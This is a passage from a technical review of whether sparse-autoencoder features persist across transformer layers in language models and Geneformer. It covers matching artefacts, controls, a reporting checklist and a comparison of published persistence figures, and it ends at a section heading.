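In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the average cosine between neighbouring layers was about −0.2, and it fell as low as −0.4 for some pairs. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. Layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or positively related. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't have this pattern. Much of the research on persistence uses GPT-2 small, so the turnover it finds may not be typical of newer models.

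Chance can't easily explain the result. Random vectors with 4,096 coordinates have cosines with a standard deviation of about 0.016. Real layer outputs cluster in fewer directions, so Patrawala and colleagues also compared neighbouring layers' contributions on different tokens, and got an average cosine of −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033. The pattern was also absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of its pretraining and began to appear after 21%.

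#### Does one layer respond to the other?

One layer's contribution could oppose the previous layer's without being caused by it. Patrawala and colleagues tested this by changing the strength of one layer's contribution before the next layer read it, from removing it to doubling it. The opposition increased almost linearly with the contribution's strength, but began to weaken above about three times the original strength. When they removed the contribution, some layers, especially early ones, wrote in its direction instead, apparently replacing it.

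They then looked at which parts of the contribution the next layer opposed. For a small change Δ to its input, a layer's response is approximately *J*Δ, where *J* is its Jacobian, the matrix of its rates of change. The residual connection passes Δ on as well, so the total change in the stream is

$$\Delta + J\Delta$$

If *J*Δ = *λ*Δ, then *λ* = −1 removes the change completely, 0 leaves it unchanged, and 0.5 enlarges it by half. The analysis used a symmetric version of *J*, which keeps the part of the response that strengthens or weakens each direction. In 50 cases of opposing layers in Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest parts of the earlier contribution clustered around −1 and +0.5. In 50 cases without opposition, they clustered around 0.

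A modest average can therefore hide large effects on individual features. Suppose a layer writes three perpendicular features, each with a strength of 1, and the next layer adds −1, 0 and +0.5 along them. The cosine between the two contributions is −0.26, close to the measured average, but the next layer has erased the first feature, left the second unchanged and made the third 50% stronger.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones. For digits inside a long number, for example, a layer might produce both "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove whichever is wrong. Consistent with this, opposition was more common for numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends on context, and increased with the length of the preceding text. They didn't test the hypothesis directly. A natural next step would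 be to identify what the removed directions represent.

#### Cancellation or a change of direction

Some of the cancellation may instead be features changing direction. Suppose a layer writes the city feature along (1, 0, 0) and the next layer adds (−0.4, 0.8, 0), as in the toy network. The cosine between the two contributions is −0.45, but their sum still carries the city information, now along (0.6, 0.8, 0).

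The Jacobian analysis doesn't fully distinguish a layer that rejects features from one that turns them. The symmetric part of the toy layer's Jacobian has eigenvalues of about −0.65 and +0.25, so a single turning feature looks like one direction weakening and another strengthening. Real layers could be rejecting some features and turning others. To tell which, researchers could check whether a classifier trained on the next layer can still recover a feature after the layer has cancelled its original direction.

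A feature that a layer has just written is a poor guide to which features later layers will have. If the next layer removes it, an SAE trained between the two layers will have a feature that lasts only one layer. If the next layer rotates its direction, the information persists but a weight-based match may fail. Features that have already passed through several layers are more likely to last, though this is an inference from the opposition being mostly between neighbouring layers.

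#### What this means for removal tests

Removal tests are also harder to interpret when later units oppose a feature. Suppose a layer writes a feature with a strength of 10 and a later unit normally subtracts 40% of it, leaving 6. Removing the original 10 also stops the subtraction, so the final strength falls from 6 to 0, a drop of 6 rather than 10. The difference of 4 comes from the lost subtraction, but it can be mistaken for later layers restoring part of the feature.

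In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much apparent self-repair works this way. They studied how four instruction-tuned models judge whether statements are true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the signal, and varied that signal in steps from its normal value to its value for the opposite answer. Of 81 directions in later layers, 68 changed their contribution to the answer roughly in proportion to the signal. Of those, 52 opposed the signal and 16 passed it on. This ratio isn't representative, because they chose directions whose weights promoted or suppressed words for truth or falsity.

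Changing a feature in steps is more informative than removing it all at once. The response of a unit that always opposes the feature should follow a straight line, while the response of a backup that starts only when the feature is lost should stay flat and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted straight lines to the results at three signal levels, and these lines predicted the results at two levels in between with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range.

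In their removal test, Laptev and colleagues also weakened the target's predecessors by varying amounts, and found that the target's activation fell nonlinearly. They take this as a sign that information was still arriving by other routes. But the activation thresholds in their SAEs would make the response nonlinear even if there were no other route. Measuring the encoder's value before the threshold is applied would avoid this problem.

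## Controls that separate real persistence from artefacts

A match rate between two layers depends both on what the network computes and on how researchers trained and compared the two dictionaries. Artefacts can make features look either more or less persistent than they are. These errors may not cancel, so each artefact needs its own check.

### Similarity by chance

Nearest-neighbour matching picks the highest of thousands of cosines, so it finds some similarity even between unrelated dictionaries. This inflates persistence. For random directions, we can work out by how much. The cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, and it exceeds *t* with a probability of roughly exp(−*t*²*d*/2). Among *N* candidates, about *N* exp(−*t*²*d*/2) will therefore exceed *t*. Setting that number to 1 gives the typical best match:

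$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{d}}$$

The formula gives about 0.09 for 16,384 features in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions. (It slightly overestimates at this size, and a more exact calculation gives the 0.08 used earlier.) It gives 0.16 for 24,576 features in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. A threshold of 0.7 is far above both values.

Real activations, however, cluster in some directions. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) grouped activation vectors from layer 6 of Pythia-160M into clusters. The average cosine between cluster centres was 0.362, but it fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean activation. The centres had pointed in similar directions mainly because they all lay on the same side of the origin.

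If the features of two dictionaries shared a component that large, each cosine would be about 0.36 plus 0.64 times the cosine of the remaining parts. For 32,768 features in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions, the best chance match would rise from 0.16 to about 0.47. SAE features needn't share such a component, since an SAE has a bias that can absorb the mean. A shared component is easy to check for by averaging the cosine over all pairs of features from the two dictionaries. If the average is well above zero, the random-direction formula doesn't apply.

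An empirical baseline avoids the assumption. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) matched features between different models by correlation, then shuffled the pairs many times to see what similarity scores random pairings would get. The comparison shows that the pairing carries information, but the test is fairly easy to pass because each real pair was chosen as the best match among thousands of candidates, while the shuffled pairs were random.

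A stricter baseline repeats the whole search on a dictionary that contains none of the model's features. One such dictionary is an SAE trained on random vectors with the same covariance as the layer's activations, so that they vary most in the same directions. Any filter used on the real matches must also be used on the baseline. Lan and colleagues, for example, dropped matches between features that fire mostly on punctuation or padding, which raised their scores considerably.

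### A shared starting point

Two dictionaries can also agree because they started training with the same decoder directions. Brzozowski and Chung examined archetypal SAEs, which earlier work had reported to be unusually consistent between training runs. Those runs had all started from identical dictionaries. With random starting points, archetypal SAEs ended up further apart than ordinary ones (an average distance of about 0.35 compared with 0.17, where distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the nearest match).

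*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports, from personal communication with Google DeepMind, that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. The paper concludes that SAE Match's positive results probably depend on this shared seed. If so, the measured persistence in Gemma 2 is too high. However, if features had stayed close to a common starting point, features with the same index would match between layers, and Balagansky and colleagues found that they generally don't. Retraining the SAEs with a different seed for each layer would test the seed's effect directly, but I know of no published attempt.

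### Two dictionaries for one layer

Different seeds, by contrast, make persistence look too low, often by a lot. Two SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds share only some of their features, so a feature can go unmatched at the next layer even if the network preserved it perfectly. The remedy is a same-layer baseline, the match rate between two SAEs trained separately on one layer.

The first two baselines in the table come from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* and the third from Gerasimov and colleagues. The next three are from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, and the last is from *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025).

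| Activations | Features in each SAE | Matched on the same layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,072 | 30% |
| Pythia-160M, MLP | 32,768 | 42% |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 16,384 | about 75% |
| Gemini text embeddings | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Gemini text embeddings | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Gemini text embeddings | 512 | 91.8% |
| ORZ-7B, sentence level | 15 | 93.3% |

All seven use a cosine threshold of 0.7, but the first two require both the encoder and the decoder to pass it, which lowers the rate. In GPT-2, SAEs with the older L1 penalty agreed much more between seeds than SAEs that keep a fixed number of active features, though the L1 SAEs reconstructed activations somewhat less accurately. More training helps only up to a point. After 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the features that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 still almost never reappeared.

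Suppose 40% of the features at layer 5 have a match at layer 6. If the same-layer baseline is 45%, the cross-layer rate is 89% of what retraining alone would give, so little has been lost between the layers. If the baseline is 90%, the ratio is 44%, and retraining doesn't explain most of the missing matches.

The ratio is better than the raw rate, but it isn't quite the share of features that persist. Let $b_i$ be the chance that a newly trained SAE finds feature *i* when the feature is present, and let $s_i$ be 1 if the network keeps the feature and 0 if it doesn't. If $b_i$ is the same at both layers, then

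$$\frac{\text{cross-layer rate}}{\text{same-layer baseline}} = \frac{\sum_i b_i s_i}{\sum_i b_i}$$

This ratio gives more weight to features that SAEs find reliably. Suppose a dictionary has 100 features. A new SAE always finds 50 of them, and 45 of those persist. It finds each of the other 50 a fifth of the time, and 10 of those persist. The expected cross-layer rate is 47% and the baseline is 60%, so the ratio is 78%, even though only 55% of the features persist.

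Gerasimov and colleagues found that features which reappear in nearly every run are much more likely to have a match at the next layer. The other features may also persist in the network, because an SAE that often misses a feature at one layer will often miss it at the next.

The baseline also changes with depth. In GPT-2, the share of features that almost never reappeared fell from 21.9% at layer 4 to 8.0% at layer 7 and 3.1% at layer 10. In Gemma 2 2B, it fell from 4.2% at layer 7 to 0.5% at layer 18. A raw match rate could therefore rise with depth even if the network kept the same share of features at every step, so one baseline for a whole model isn't enough.

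#### What the unstable features are

An unstable feature may be one of several ways to describe the same part of the activation space, like the rotated neurons in the CKA example. With a threshold of 0.7, we would count four neurons as lost and four as new in that example, although both sets of neurons span the same space.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from one SAE run on GPT-2 rarely reappeared individually in other runs, but the main directions they spanned also accounted well for the other runs' unstable features. In synthetic data with 80 features in general positions and 20 confined to a single plane, SAEs recovered the 80 in almost every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. So before calling a group of features lost, researchers should check whether the later dictionary spans the same directions.

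Unstable features also matter less to the model. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and removing them did far less damage to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable features. A plain match rate counts both kinds equally, but Suvorikova and colleagues weight each feature by its energy, the average of its squared activation. I'd report both rates, since a large gap between them means most of the turnover is among weak or rare features.

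### Same direction, different effect

In two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether features with matching directions also have the same effect. Li trained five SAEs on one layer from different seeds, matched their features one-to-one by decoder cosine, and removed a feature and its match in separate runs. If the removals change the model's final output by δ and δ′, the error is

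$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

summed over 500 images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, meaning that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first.

| Layer | Features in each SAE | Pairs that pass | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 11.9% | 59% |
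| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 40.5% | Not reported |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41.3% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 69.9% | 89% |

No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. When the SAEs were trained on random vectors with the right covariance, one of 5,120 pairs passed. Chance and covariance therefore don't explain the real matches, but at layer 6 about two fifths of the pairs that met the usual 0.7 standard still had clearly different effects.

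The contrast between layers 6 and 11 is harder to interpret. At equal width the pass rate rises from 12% to 40.5%, but a removal at layer 6 also passes through more later layers. The layer-6 SAEs had 552 active features per token, which is very dense. (The 40.5% comes from the setting that Li used to develop the test, so it is a slightly less clean result than the others.)

Most failures were already visible at the layer itself. Let *c* be the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ the cosine between the two features' activations, and *r* the ratio of their overall strengths. The error in what the two features add to the layer is then

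$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

With equal strengths, a decoder cosine of 0.95 and an activation cosine of 0.8, the error is 2 − 1.52 = 0.48, which clearly fails. Li used this quantity to predict the outcome of the full test and was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs on the main test images. Calculating it also takes much less compute than the full test, because it doesn't require running the later layers. One wrong prediction persisted on new images, so the full test isn't redundant.

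### Features that recur across dictionary sizes

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on the outputs of two text-embedding models, and checked whether the features of smaller dictionaries reappeared in every larger one. For dictionaries of 4,096 features, 72.6% did in one model and 69.4% in the other. Frequent features were more likely to recur, though the link was weaker in the smallest dictionaries.

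They also ran controls that cross-layer studies usually lack. Retraining the smaller Gemini dictionaries with another seed hardly changed the share of features that recurred (from 72.6% to 72.7% for 4,096 features). That overall rate can stay steady even when many individual features differ between seeds.

Differences in sparsity reduced matching more than differences in seed. Two Gemini dictionaries of 4,096 features matched 87.0% of the time when they differed by seed, but only 72.0% when one allowed 32 active features and the other 128. A cross-layer study whose two SAEs differ that much in sparsity could lose a similar share of matches even if the features didn't change between layers. The SAE Match experiments used SAEs with uneven sparsity, so this could have affected their results.

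Li's study and the one by Peng and colleagues both compare dictionaries of the same activations, so neither measures persistence through depth. The size of the artefacts they find and the design of their controls still apply to comparisons between layers. Differences in seed, sparsity or dictionary size can each remove matches even when the activations are the same, and two features with a high decoder cosine may still have different effects.

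Li's test needs care when used across layers. Removing a feature at layer 5 also removes whatever layer 6 would have done with it, so even a feature that passes unchanged from layer 5 to layer 6 can have different effects when removed at each layer. The shortcut formula also assumes the layers share coordinates, so features whose coordinates drift between layers will fail the test.

### Splitting and absorption

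Splitting and absorption can both make a persistent feature look lost. A feature can split when dictionaries differ in sparsity or in size, as with the San Francisco feature in the first section. In absorption, a general feature survives but stays off whenever a particular narrow feature is active, and the narrow feature supplies the general feature's contribution as well as its own.

Peng and colleagues explain splitting with a "pet" property that is active whenever "dog" or "cat" is. A dictionary with room for one feature learns a blend that fires on all pets. With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no feature fires on pets in general. With room for three, it can learn all three separately, so the general feature can reappear.

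Something similar happened with words that start with "a". In the Gemini dictionary of 512 features, the best feature for these words fired on 96% of those starting with "ab". In the dictionary of 2,048 it fired on 24%, and in the largest on 95%. The feature in the middle dictionary still pointed almost entirely in the general "a" direction, so it would have counted as the same feature in a comparison of decoders, even though it missed most of the "ab" words. The dip vanished when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from forcing dictionaries to be too sparse.

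Activity-based matching will detect these changes but may overstate them. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if a narrow feature takes over a share *m* of a general feature's energy, the two have a co-activation of √*m*. If a feature splits evenly into four, each part has a co-activation of 0.5 with the original, so none would pass a threshold of 0.7 even though the parts together keep all of its energy. By the same calculation, a general feature that loses a share φ of its energy to absorption has a co-activation of √(1 − φ) with the original, or 0.71 when it loses half.

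Their transport method lets one feature have several partners and reports the share that goes to each, here 25% to each of four. The shares can be read exactly this way only if no other features compete for the same match. A simpler precaution is to use dictionaries of the same size and sparsity at both layers, then repeat the comparison at a second size. Equal settings don't fully solve the problem, because 16,384 features may be enough for one layer and too few for another.

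### Features left in the reconstruction error

Features also look lost when the later layer's SAE fails to reconstruct them. For GPT-2's layer 7, Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs left 13.8% of the variance unexplained with 32 active features and 10.8% with 64. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 adds so little to the average error that even a very accurate SAE could miss it.

The check in GPT-2 small found no lost features in the later SAE's reconstruction error, but it looked only along the features' old directions. A broader check would train one linear probe to predict the earlier feature's activation from that error, and another to predict it from the later SAE's features. If only the first probe works on held-out text, the feature is still present in the network but missing from the later SAE's dictionary. The probes also need a control, such as shuffled activations, because a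 probe with hundreds of inputs can fit a rare feature by chance.

Recovering the missing features is harder than detecting them. In their synthetic data, Gerasimov and colleagues added the reconstruction error back to the contribution of each unstable feature and clustered the results. This partly recovered the true features, but they had to know the number of true features in advance.

### Where to put the threshold

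A similarity threshold can make persistence look higher or lower than it is, and there is seldom a natural place to set it. The clearest case for a cosine threshold of 0.7 comes from comparing SAEs trained on the same layer. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, the cosines formed two groups, close matches and poor ones, so the cut-off between them didn't have to be exact. Across layers, features whose directions have partly rotated could fill the gap between those groups.

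Without a clear gap in the similarity scores, the number of matches depends heavily on the threshold. Peng and colleagues compared the activity of features in the largest dictionaries for their two embedding models, and found about 11,000 matches at a correlation threshold of 0.7 but 27,000 at 0.5. Comparisons tend to depend less on the threshold than absolute rates do. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold, the share of stable features changed for every type of SAE, but the order of the types stayed the same. The best practice is to plot the cross-layer rate, the same-layer baseline and the chance level over a range of thresholds. If the ratio of the first two stays the same, the conclusion doesn't depend on the threshold.

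### Vague and wrong descriptions

Vague descriptions make different features look the same, and wrong ones make identical features look different. A good score doesn't rule out either problem. The score usually measures how well a language model can use the description to predict which passages activate the feature. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, and many of the features still scored highly. Most of those features did not reappear with another seed.

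A feature with a high-scoring description can also lack a counterpart in another run. In the Pythia SAEs, the description of one feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations scored 0.865, but the feature's best match in another run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10.

Two easy checks can improve a comparison based on descriptions. Researchers should mix shuffled pairs in with the real ones, without telling the judge which are which, to measure how often it labels a pair "same" by default. They can also test whether each feature's description predicts the other feature's activity. If it doesn't, similar wording is not evidence that the features match.

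### A checklist for reporting a persistence figure

1. Name the model, the layers and the activations (residual stream or block output), and state the criterion of sameness and the pairing rule.
2. Give the size, sparsity, training data, seed and explained variance of each dictionary. Keep the size, sparsity and data equal across layers, and use different seeds.
3. Run the same search on a dictionary with nothing to find, and report the match rate it gives by chance.
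4. Measure the same-layer baseline at both layers with the same rule, and print it beside the cross-layer rate.
5. Show all three rates over a range of thresholds, counting features equally and then by energy.
6. Before calling a feature lost, look for several partners, a shared subspace and a trace in the reconstruction error.
7. Test a random sample of the matched pairs on new text, and by intervention if the claim is about what the features do.

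## How much persists, by depth, kind of feature and model

Published figures for the share of features that persist between neighbouring layers range from about 2% to more than 95%. The table has one row per study. All the studies examine language models except the last, Kendiukhov (2026), *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, which examines a model of gene activity in single cells.

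| Study | Model | What counts as the same | Layers apart | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balcells and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Activations correlate at 0.95 or more | 1 | Under half persist, falling to about 20% in later layers |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-2 | A language model judges the descriptions similar | 1 and 6 | 68% and 23% |
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B | Decoder cosine of at least 0.3 | 1 | 13% and 17% from layer 0; 60–70% and over 95% in later layers |
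| Balagansky and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Weight matches have similar descriptions | Up to 15 | Few matches before layer 10, then similarity for about five layers |
| Laptev and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | The nearest earlier feature is active on the same token | 1 | The share inherited from the stream alone rises from layer 16 |
| Szablewski and Masiak | Gemma 2 2B | A linear map predicts the feature's strength | 1 or more | Many features above an R² of 0.95 over short jumps, fewer in later layers |
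| Lawson and colleagues | Pythia, up to 1.4B | One feature of a shared dictionary is active at several layers | All | On one token, 1–10% of the feature's overall spread |
| Lindsey and colleagues | 18-layer model | One activation, with a direction for each layer | All | Many features span most or all layers |
| Kendiukhov | Geneformer | Decoder cosine above 0.7 | 1 | 2–3% |

No two of these studies use the same test, so the table can't rank the models.

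### Do late layers inherit their features?

On Gemma 2 2B, weight matching works best after layer 10, and judging by flow graphs, the last ten layers seem to mostly pass on features they receive. Szablewski and Masiak found that linear transport weakens with depth in the same model, and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They suggest that early layers have room for new features, but that once the residual stream fills up, later layers delete old features in favour of new or nonlinearly transformed ones. The 80% turnover in the later layers of GPT-2 small seems to support this view.

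Balcells and colleagues and Cho and colleagues used the same public SAEs for GPT-2 small, so it provides the cleanest check on these claims. In the later layers, about 20% of features have a partner with a correlation of 0.95, while 60–70% have one with a decoder cosine of 0.3. Because the network and the dictionaries are the same, the gap of 40 to 50 points comes from the difference between the matching tests.

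Part of that gap must come from the thresholds, since one is strict and the other lenient. But a feature may also keep its direction and fire on different inputs. Cho and colleagues counted 331 features at layer 0 of GPT-2 that respond almost entirely to one word, and only 17 at layer 1. Nearly all of the 331 must therefore either disappear or start responding more broadly, and a comparison of weights can miss this broadening.

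In GPT-2, both tests show that persistence falls with depth. By the cosine test, 84% of features persist from layer 1 to layer 2, compared with 60–70% between later layers. In Gemma 2 2B, persistence by the same test rises with depth, from 48% to over 95%. The difference may come from the models themselves or from their SAEs. GPT-2's dictionaries have 32 features for every dimension of the residual stream and Gemma's have seven, so GPT-2's may divide features more finely, making them harder to match.

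The order of the two models reverses when Cho and colleagues compare the dictionaries' main directions, with GPT-2 averaging 0.92 in later layers and Gemma 0.51. GPT-2's late dictionaries therefore share their main directions even though many of their individual features don't match. Either finer splitting of features or unstable features within a stable subspace would produce this pattern.

The disagreement within Gemma may arise because unpredictable changes in feature strength lower the transport scores but don't affect the flow graphs. The factors above don't explain it. Sparsity probably doesn't either, because the SAEs that Balagansky and colleagues used had 70 to 78 active features per token at every layer from 15 to 24.

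R² can also be low when the prediction error is small, if the feature's strength varies little. Suppose the typical error is 1. If a feature's strength has a standard deviation of 5 over the tokens where it is active, R² is 1 − 1/25 = 0.96. If the standard deviation is 1.5, R² is 0.56. A late feature that fires at about the same strength every time would therefore have a low R² even if the stream carried it reliably. Szablewski and Masiak also caution that they selected different features for each target layer, so their averages for different layers may not be comparable.

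The studies also count features differently. Balcells and colleagues count each dictionary entry once, while Laptev and colleagues count the features active on sampled tokens. Suppose a layer has 100 common features, each active on one token in ten, and 900 rare ones, each active on one token in 1,000. If only the common features persist, 10% of the dictionary persists. But an average token has 10 common features active and 0.9 rare ones, so 92% of active features persist.

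Laptev and colleagues also set no minimum similarity in their count. If a feature's nearest match is an unrelated feature that fires on a fifth of tokens, that match will look like a predecessor a fifth of the time. The mix of origins in the late layers varied between code, stories and other text, so there may be no single share of inherited features.

An experiment could separate these explanations by training SAEs on every layer of both models, with the same sparsity and the same number of features per dimension. Training two SAEs per layer from different seeds would give a same-layer baseline. The experiment would then measure the decoder cosine, activation correlation and R² between each feature and its candidate matches at the next layer, using the same text throughout.

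| Explanation | Expected result in late layers |
|---|---|
| Strict threshold | Many correlations just below 0.95 |
| Same direction, different activity | High cosine, low correlation |
| Drift | Low cosine, high correlation |
| Changing strength | Active on the same tokens, low R² |
| Method of counting | A large gap between counting entries and counting active features |
| Real difference between models | A gap that remains after dividing by the same-layer baselines |

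A much easier first step would be to run Balcells and colleagues' correlation test on Gemma's existing SAEs. Until someone does, the choice of test seems to matter more than the choice of model. Changing the test shifts the GPT-2 figure by 40 to 50 points, while changing the model under the cosine test shifts the result by about 25 to 35.

### Features that respond to one word

Persistence also seems to depend on the kind of feature. Cho and colleagues studied single-token features, such as one for "Manhattan" and one for "triangle", among 3.9 million SAE features from six models. They used the 20 tokens that activate each feature most strongly. If the two highest activations are $v_1$ and $v_2$, the feature must satisfy

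$$\frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1} \ge 0.3$$

A feature with top activations of 10 and 6 has a ratio of 0.4 and passes. At least 12 of the 20 tokens must also be forms of one complete word.

In GPT-2 small, 364 features met this definition, 91% of them at layer 0. Gemma 2 2B's single-token features were spread much more evenly across layers, but they were counted with a different method. That method compares each feature's decoder direction with the model's word embeddings and selects only the most sharply aligned 1% or so of features in each layer, which partly explains the even spread.

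#### Persistence from layer 0 to layer 1

To measure persistence, Cho and colleagues compared each feature's similarity across layers with that of random vector pairs. From layer 0 to layer 1 of GPT-2, single-token features scored 10.7 standard deviations above chance. All other features, which the paper calls polysemantic even when they cleanly represent a broader topic, scored 4.0. Single-token features also changed direction less from layer 1 to layer 2. The suggested reason is that a word's identity stays fixed, while other features combine information from the context and must change as more is added.

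The lower score may be due to chance. If each score is for a feature's best match, even random vectors would score high, because the most similar of 24,576 random directions would be about 4.1 standard deviations above the average similarity. The polysemantic features would then be no more similar across these layers than random vectors, while the single-token features would still be well above chance.

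The scale of the scores is also unclear. Random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions have cosines with a standard deviation of 0.036, so even two identical vectors would score only 28. But the paper's strongly persistent pairs score above 50, so the random comparison must have had a much narrower spread, at least for those pairs. It is therefore safer to use the scores to rank pairs than to measure how similar their features are.

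#### Do persistent features keep their meaning?

Cho and colleagues measured how similar the automatic descriptions of paired features were, using a model that turns sentences into vectors. In GPT-2, the average similarity was 0.682 for pairs with scores above 50, against 0.157 for pairs with scores below 5. In Gemma 2 2B the averages were 0.61 and 0.32. Directions that persist therefore tend to keep their meaning in both models, though the gap is smaller in Gemma.

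The strongly persistent pairs were mostly features for names, such as "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott". This complicates the comparison, because two descriptions of a feature for "Cruz" will almost certainly both mention "Cruz", while two descriptions of a vaguer feature can differ even if the feature hasn't changed. Comparing strong and weak pairs among names alone would remove the advantage that names have.

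#### Deleting them at different depths

To test what single-token features do, Cho and colleagues subtracted each one from the residual stream wherever it was active. They measured the change in the logit of its word, the score the model gives that word before converting scores to probabilities. They tested 208 layers, counting each combination of model and SAE family separately. In 178 of these layers, subtracting single-token features lowered the word's logit significantly more than subtracting control features of similar strength.

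They also measured disruption at later layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream at those layers. The table compares the first and last quarters of Gemma 2 2B's layers for two families of SAEs.

| SAEs | Logit change, early | Logit change, late | Later disruption, early | Later disruption, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | −0.020 | −0.262 | 29,000 | 4,000 |
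| BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 | 64,000 | 4,000 |

Late deletions damaged the word's own logit about 13 to 30 times more than early deletions did, while early deletions disrupted the layers that followed more. Gemma 3 1B had the same pattern with smaller effects, and damage to the logit also rose with depth in Gemma 2 9B.

Some of the early disruption may come from adding up effects over more layers. In a 26-layer model, layers in the first quarter have roughly seven to nine times as many layers after them as those in the last quarter. That could explain all of the Gemma Scope ratio of about seven, but not all of the BatchTopK ratio of 16.

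In Llama 3.1 8B, damage falls with depth instead of rising. The average logit change was −1.83 at layer 1, −0.99 at layer 16 and −0.11 at layer 30. Llama's SAEs come from another family, Llama Scope, so either the model or the SAEs could explain the difference. Cho and colleagues found large differences between SAE families even on the same model.

In their recovery test, they deleted a feature and checked whether its word kept roughly the same rank in the logit lens at that layer, meaning no worse than twice its earlier rank (or fifth place, for words near the top). The word kept its rank for 62–71% of features in the two Gemma 2 models with Gemma Scope, and for 96–98% in the two models with Llama Scope. In the Llama Scope models, the stream evidently held most of the information about the word outside the deleted feature. This matters for persistence because a single-token feature could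 disappear from the dictionary at the next layer while the stream still held information about its word.

### Models of gene activity

The lowest persistence figures come from Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on about 30 million cells. Its input is a list of a cell's genes ranked by activity, with one token per gene. Kendiukhov trained one SAE per layer on activations from 2,000 cells of the human cell line K562. Each SAE had 4,608 features and kept the 32 strongest at each position.

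Only 2.5% of layer-0 features had a match at layer 1 with a decoder cosine similarity above 0.7. The share fell to 1.5% at layer 4 and 0.2% at layer 8. One feature had a match at layer 10, and none did from layer 12 onwards. 98.2% of layer-0 features appeared in at most three layers. Kendiukhov reports that neighbouring layers elsewhere in the model also share 2–3% of their features.

Most of Geneformer's few persistent features matched nothing in biological databases. Kendiukhov compared the genes that activate each feature with known pathways, protein interactions and other gene sets. Of the short-lived layer-0 features, 59.6% matched at least one set, compared with 3.7% (about three of 83) of those lasting four to ten layers. Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer rebuilds its biological content at every layer. In the language models, however, the most persistent features were often the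 easiest to describe.

Activity gives a different picture. Kendiukhov also compared layers five or six apart using pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

where the probabilities are the shares of positions on which features *i* and *j* are active, together or separately. A score of 3 means that they are active together eight times as often as chance predicts. Between 97.4% and 99.8% of features had at least one later partner above that level. In scGPT, a 12-layer single-cell model, the equivalent range was 86.6% to 95.5%.

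A score of 3 is a low threshold for calling two features the same. An average Geneformer feature is active on 32/4,608 = 0.69% of positions. If two features of this frequency had a score of 3, each would be active on only 5.6% of the positions where the other is active. However, the best partners had average scores of 6.6 to 6.8, which would mean an overlap of 68–77% for two such features. Many features may therefore have drifted instead of disappearing.

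High scores can have other explanations. A rare later feature can score highly by firing on a small part of the earlier feature's positions. Two different features can also fire together because both respond to the same gene, which stays at the same position throughout the network. But at least some information survives the change of directions. When Kendiukhov deleted features at layer 11, the final output changed 2.36 times as much, in the median case, for genes linked to the feature as for other genes.

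#### Model, data or method?

Geneformer and language models differ mainly in later layers, where language models keep more of their features than at layer 0 and Geneformer apparently doesn't. The detailed Geneformer figures all start at layer 0, where GPT-2 and Gemma also keep few of their features, even with a cosine threshold of 0.3. At a threshold of 0.7, GPT-2 and Gemma would keep fewer, perhaps about as few as Geneformer.

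Training could explain much of that contrast. Each Geneformer SAE was trained on five passes over one million positions in batches of 4,096, or only about 1,200 weight updates, whereas Lawson and colleagues trained theirs on a billion tokens. SAEs that keep a fixed number of active features, as the Geneformer ones do, can also learn quite different features from different random seeds. Kendiukhov reports no comparison between SAEs trained on the same Geneformer layer, and even those might share only a few per cent of their features.

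The data may contribute too. A single cell line is much less varied than general text, and if many properties vary together, SAE training may not strongly favor one set of directions over another. Kendiukhov trained SAEs on a mix of tissues at four layers, but used them to test whether features reflect gene regulation, not to measure how many layers they persist through.

The best next step would be to retrain the SAE for one middle layer with a new seed. A same-layer match rate of 3% would mean the method explains the result, while a rate of 60% would suggest that Geneformer or its data is responsible. Training SAEs the same way on GPT-2 would then help separate the method's effect from the model's. For now, the method is the simplest explanation, and the 2–3% figure is weak evidence that Geneformer replaces its features at every layer.

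### Skipping, swapping and repeating layers

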